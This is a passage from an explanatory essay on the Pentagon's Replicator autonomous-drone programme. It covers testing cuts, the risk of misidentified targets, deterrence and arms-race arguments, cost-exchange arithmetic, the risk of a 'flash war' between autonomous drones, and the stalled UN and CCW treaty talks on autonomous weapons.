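Sending more drones makes up for losses but not for misidentification. Suppose 1,000 drones set out, 15 percent arrive, and 2 percent of those attack the wrong object, for a total of three wrong strikes. If better navigation raises the share that arrive to 75 percent and recognition stays the same, wrong strikes rise to 15. A commander could keep wrong strikes to three by sending only 200 drones, but Replicator was meant to send many.

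Every weapon sometimes hits people its users did not intend to hit, so it would be unfair to demand perfection only of drones. They should be compared, regardless of price, with whatever a commander would use instead, such as artillery or a crewed aircraft. A low price justifies accepting more crashes but not more strikes on the wrong targets, and testers should be much stricter about those strikes.

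### What happened to the testers

The critics' complaint about testing became stronger after Hicks left office. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He wrote that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

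The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The weapon programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of cancellations and mergers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that remaining staff told auditors they now covered programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also feared that the services might use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

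Hegseth made the cuts 21 months after Hicks announced Replicator, so they can't explain faults in the systems she approved. They matter more for the drones that DAWG and the services are buying now. Outsiders will also find it harder to learn how those drones perform. Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, wrote to Hegseth that the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon has also sharply reduced its work on assessing risks to civilians, which is directly relevant to preventing strikes on the wrong targets.

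Steckler argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing rather than drastically cut it. He wants the Pentagon to expand its test ranges and simulators, and to hire people who will attack autonomous systems as an enemy would, by fooling their sensors and corrupting their training data. He thinks trials by ordinary troops may be enough for cheap systems with narrow abilities, while machines that carry out complex operations need closer scrutiny. A cheap drone that picks its own targets also needs closer scrutiny, because the harm it can do doesn't depend on its price.

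His reasons are partly practical, since troops won't use equipment they distrust. In 2024, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis, a US warship captain put off installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. If less testing leads to more such delays, buying drones faster won't get them into use any sooner.

GAO had recommended a similar approach in December 2025, which included involving testers from the start, testing repeatedly and using digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a weapon. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had acted on none of them by 12 August 2026.

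## Whether Replicator deters war or feeds an arms race

Hicks thought buying thousands of drones would make war less likely. When she announced Replicator, she said she wanted China's leaders to weigh the risks of attacking and conclude every day that "today is not the day". Her opponents expected China to build swarms in response, which could bring both countries closer to an unintended war. Better testing would make the drones safer to use, but it wouldn't settle this disagreement.

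### The case for numbers

To invade Taiwan, China would have to ship an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. It would fight close to its own ports, airfields and missile batteries, while most American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific. The American forces already in the region depend on a few aircraft carriers and large air bases, which Chinese missiles can threaten. Several thousand scattered drones have no such weak point, and they may also make a surprise attack less tempting, because destroying 50 of them would not change the course of a war the way sinking a carrier could.

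Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, gave the best-known description of how such a force might fight. He told The Washington Post in June 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to make the invaders miserable for a month and give him time for everything else. Replicator was a way to buy some of the machines for this battle plan. Hicks and Sherman write that cheap autonomous systems already topped the list of technologies the command had asked DIU to accelerate.

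Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, supplied the theory, which he calls "precise mass". For decades, a military could have many inaccurate weapons or a few accurate ones, because accuracy was expensive. Cheap commercial sensors and software now let it have many fairly accurate ones. According to Hicks and Sherman, he had advocated this change for a decade, and analysis by a small team he advised helped set the goal of "multiple thousands".

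The drones have to be close enough to reach their targets, however. A Switchblade 600 can fly roughly 40 kilometres. Troops on Taiwan could use it against landing craft nearing the beach, but from Guam, more than 2,500 kilometres away, it's useless until a ship or aircraft carries it closer. The uncrewed boats and long-range strike weapons the Pentagon also bought could reduce this problem, but it has published too little about them for outsiders to judge by how much.

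### What it costs to shoot one down

Defenders of Replicator also expect it to exhaust China's defences. The cost-exchange ratio measures part of this, and it depends on how many shots the defender needs:

cost-exchange ratio = (shots per kill × price of one shot) ÷ price of the drone

A ratio above 1 means the defender spends more than the attacker. Responsible Statecraft's figure for a Switchblade 600 was well over $100,000, so using $100,000 overstates the ratio a little. China doesn't publish what its naval interceptors cost, so this estimate uses the American SM-2, a ship-launched missile that Politico priced at about $2.1 million in 2023. If a ship fires two at a $100,000 drone to be safe, it spends $4.2 million, a ratio of 42.

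The table compares this with cheaper defences. The prices in the last two rows are illustrative.

| What the defender fires | Shots per kill | Cost per kill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-2, $2.1 million | 2 | $4.2 million | 42 |
| SM-2, $2.1 million | 1 | $2.1 million | 21 |
| Small missile, $100,000 | 2 | $200,000 | 2 |
| Interceptor drone, $5,000 | 3 | $15,000 | 0.15 |

The attacker also pays for drones that never arrive. If jamming stops half of them before anyone fires, the attacker spends $200,000 for each drone the ship has to shoot down, and the ratio in the top row falls to 21.

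The captain's decision can still be sound at a ratio of 42, because a $4.2 million defence is cheap if it saves a ship full of troops. The bigger danger is running out of missiles. A Chinese Type 052D destroyer has 64 launch cells. If every cell held one air-defence missile and the ship fired two at each drone, 32 drones costing $3.2 million would empty it. In practice, some cells hold other weapons, and the ship also has guns and jammers. Still, the limited supply of missiles is a stronger argument for Replicator than the price comparison, because a ship can't easily reload its cells during a battle.

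The same arithmetic applies to American ships. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that one Chinese company, DJI, had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small drones and many of their components. If war becomes a contest to produce weapons cheaply, China may have the advantage.

### Whether China would simply copy it

Hartung, the Quincy Institute researcher, has long argued that American faith in decisive new technology tends to end in disappointment. His examples include the "electronic battlefield" of sensors in Vietnam and Ronald Reagan's Star Wars missile shield. Replicator's critics expect rivals to match it, leaving both sides with more weapons but no safer. Horowitz's theory supports their case, because the commercial parts that make precise mass affordable for the United States are available to everyone else.

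A temporary advantage might still be worth having. Hicks and Sherman describe the aim as extending a "near-term operational advantage" over China's military, and a country that expects the greatest danger within a few years may accept that its lead won't last. Some of the advantage could also remain after China builds similar drones. An invader of Taiwan has to bring large ships across open water, so cheap drones on both sides may help the defender more. This benefit is less certain if China uses its own drones to destroy the launchers on Taiwan before the ships sail.

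Public Citizen and the other groups that wrote to Austin in March 2024 feared that American ambiguity about autonomous weapons could by itself encourage others to build them. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior Pentagon officials say the United States "may be compelled" to develop these weapons if its competitors do. If Chinese officials reason the same way, each government can treat the other's preparations as grounds for its own.

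### Whether Replicator caused a race

Replicator didn't start this competition, since the United States, China and Russia all had relevant programmes years before Hicks's speech. In October 2016, American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones that flew as a swarm. The following June, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 drones together, and in 2020 it showed a truck-mounted launcher for swarms of loitering munitions. Russia unveiled its Lancet loitering munition in 2019.

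Whether Replicator accelerated the competition is harder to establish. Chinese state television covered it within days, which shows that China noticed. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the Chinese military displayed new uncrewed aircraft and large underwater vehicles. But such machines take years to develop, so work on some of them had probably begun before Replicator was announced in August 2023. Militaries were also learning the value of cheap drones from the war in Ukraine. Better evidence of cause would be a Chinese order or budget increase that officials had justified by citing Replicator, or a clear change in Chinese purchases that the lessons of Ukraine couldn't explain, but neither is publicly known.

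Defenders reply that the arms race was already under way and that American restraint wouldn't have stopped it. They are right that it had begun, and probably right that China wouldn't have abandoned its drones if Hicks had cancelled Replicator. But the United States could still speed up the race by pursuing the program.

Both sides struggle to keep their claims consistent. Hicks wanted Beijing to take Replicator seriously enough to postpone an attack, but leaders who took it that seriously would presumably also look for ways to counter it. Opponents can't easily dismiss Replicator as a few hundred unreliable drones and also blame it for changing Chinese military policy. The announcement may have influenced China more than the deliveries did, which would make both the deterrence and the arms-race arguments partly true.

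### Whether drones make it easier to start a war

Leaders hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers will die. If they can send machines instead, they may use force in disputes they would otherwise have negotiated. The UN resolution on autonomous weapons that a General Assembly committee approved in 2025 lists this danger, along with miscalculation and "the risk of an emerging arms race", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

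Research on remotely piloted drones gives this argument mixed support. In work published in 2022, political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that national security professionals playing out versions of the same simulated crisis were more restrained when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump similarly called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

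Drones may make leaders readier to begin a confrontation but less inclined to escalate after losing one. How far this applies to Replicator depends on what the drones do. An unarmed scout shot down over the Taiwan Strait could give both sides room to back away. A loitering munition that sinks a landing ship kills hundreds of people, and the munition's lack of a crew would give the Chinese government no reason to be more forgiving.

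Amy Zegart, another political scientist, surveyed more than 250 foreign military officers about drones and threats. She concluded that drones could make a threat more believable, because a country can keep up a fight in which it loses few lives. If few Americans would die, China has more reason to believe that the United States would fight, which helps deterrence. But an American president also has less reason to avoid fighting, which worries the critics.

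### Whether machines could escalate before anyone intervenes

Drones could escalate a crisis rapidly even if neither side wants a war. Suppose American and Chinese drones patrol close to each other during a crisis, and both sides have authorised them to return fire. A Chinese drone misclassifies a sharp turn as an attack and shoots. The nearest American drones fire back and transmit the position of the ship that launched the Chinese drone, and other American drones attack the ship. Sailors die before officers in Honolulu and Beijing understand what happened, even though each drone followed its rules.

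Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first version of Directive 3000.09, calls this a "flash war". The term comes from the stock market's flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive prices down sharply within minutes. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when that happens, but no outside authority can halt both sides when two militaries fight.

RAND, an American research institute, explored the problem in a wargame published in 2020, in which China faced the United States and its allies and all had highly automated forces. The speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, and so loosened human control at the most dangerous moments. The researchers suggested that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, since a country shows its commitment by putting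 its own people in harm's way. That suggestion counts against Hicks's case and conflicts somewhat with Zegart's survey. However, the study was exploratory, and one wargame can show that something is possible without showing how likely it is.

Klare, who writes for the Arms Control Association, is particularly worried that if swarms become good at finding mobile missile launchers, a government may fear that its opponent is preparing to destroy its nuclear forces. China makes this worse by arming some DF-26 missiles with conventional warheads and others with nuclear ones. An American drone hunting conventional launchers might destroy a nuclear one, and Chinese leaders would have to decide quickly whether the strike was an accident.

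The standard Switchblade would slow such an exchange because it waits for an operator. The danger grows if Chinese jamming in the Taiwan Strait leads commanders to switch weapons to autonomous operation.

### The treaty campaign and the American alternative

Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that would ban systems that people can't meaningfully control and those that target people, and would regulate how militaries use the rest. The campaign has said much less about Replicator. Its chronology, *The story so far*, covers UN votes, papal speeches and Google's decision to drop its pledge against weapons work, but has no entry for Replicator between 2023 and 2025. Public Citizen made the specific case against the programme.

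Stop Killer Robots made its best-known attack on American policy six months before Hicks's announcement. On 16 February 2023 the State Department proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles. Ousman Noor, the campaign's government relations manager, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Gizmodo quoted him in *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon’s directive ‘the most backwards position’*, a misleading headline because Noor was attacking the State Department's declaration, not the Pentagon's directive.

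He compared the declaration with Washington's own earlier position. The United States had joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Britain in a proposal that recognised a need to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The campaign complained in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) that the declaration did neither. The Arms Control Association, a gentler critic, called the declaration a positive signal in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration.

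The State Department preferred principles because it feared that a treaty would prevent law-abiding countries from using a fast-changing technology in legitimate and even life-saving ways, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Trump administration still objects to a treaty. An American working paper of 4 November 2026, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), argues that states can agree on and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty. It also says that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding document.

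The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. These resolutions are not binding, and the 2025 text didn't start treaty negotiations. In 2024, Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

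Supporters of a treaty hoped to do better in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

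In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, whose employer, Lex International, supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for weakening earlier drafts, but the last-minute objections he reports were Russian.

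The conference gave states until 2028 to work on this instrument and left open whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States got a shorter timetable than it had proposed but avoided committing to a treaty.

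Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that their decision will depend partly on the next two years of talks. The precedent is the Oslo Process, which produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008 without needing every government's consent. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar treaty might restrain many countries and make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it wouldn't bind the militaries facing each other across the Taiwan Strait.

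Even if the major powers joined, checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles or launchers, but a count of drones wouldn't show which ones troops would switch to autonomous use. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a reason to keep its own drones ready for autonomous use. The treaty that campaigners want might also leave much of Replicator unrestricted. Rules against targeting people and against weapons beyond human control could still permit a supervised drone that attacks warships in a defined stretch of sea, which is close to what Paparo had in mind.
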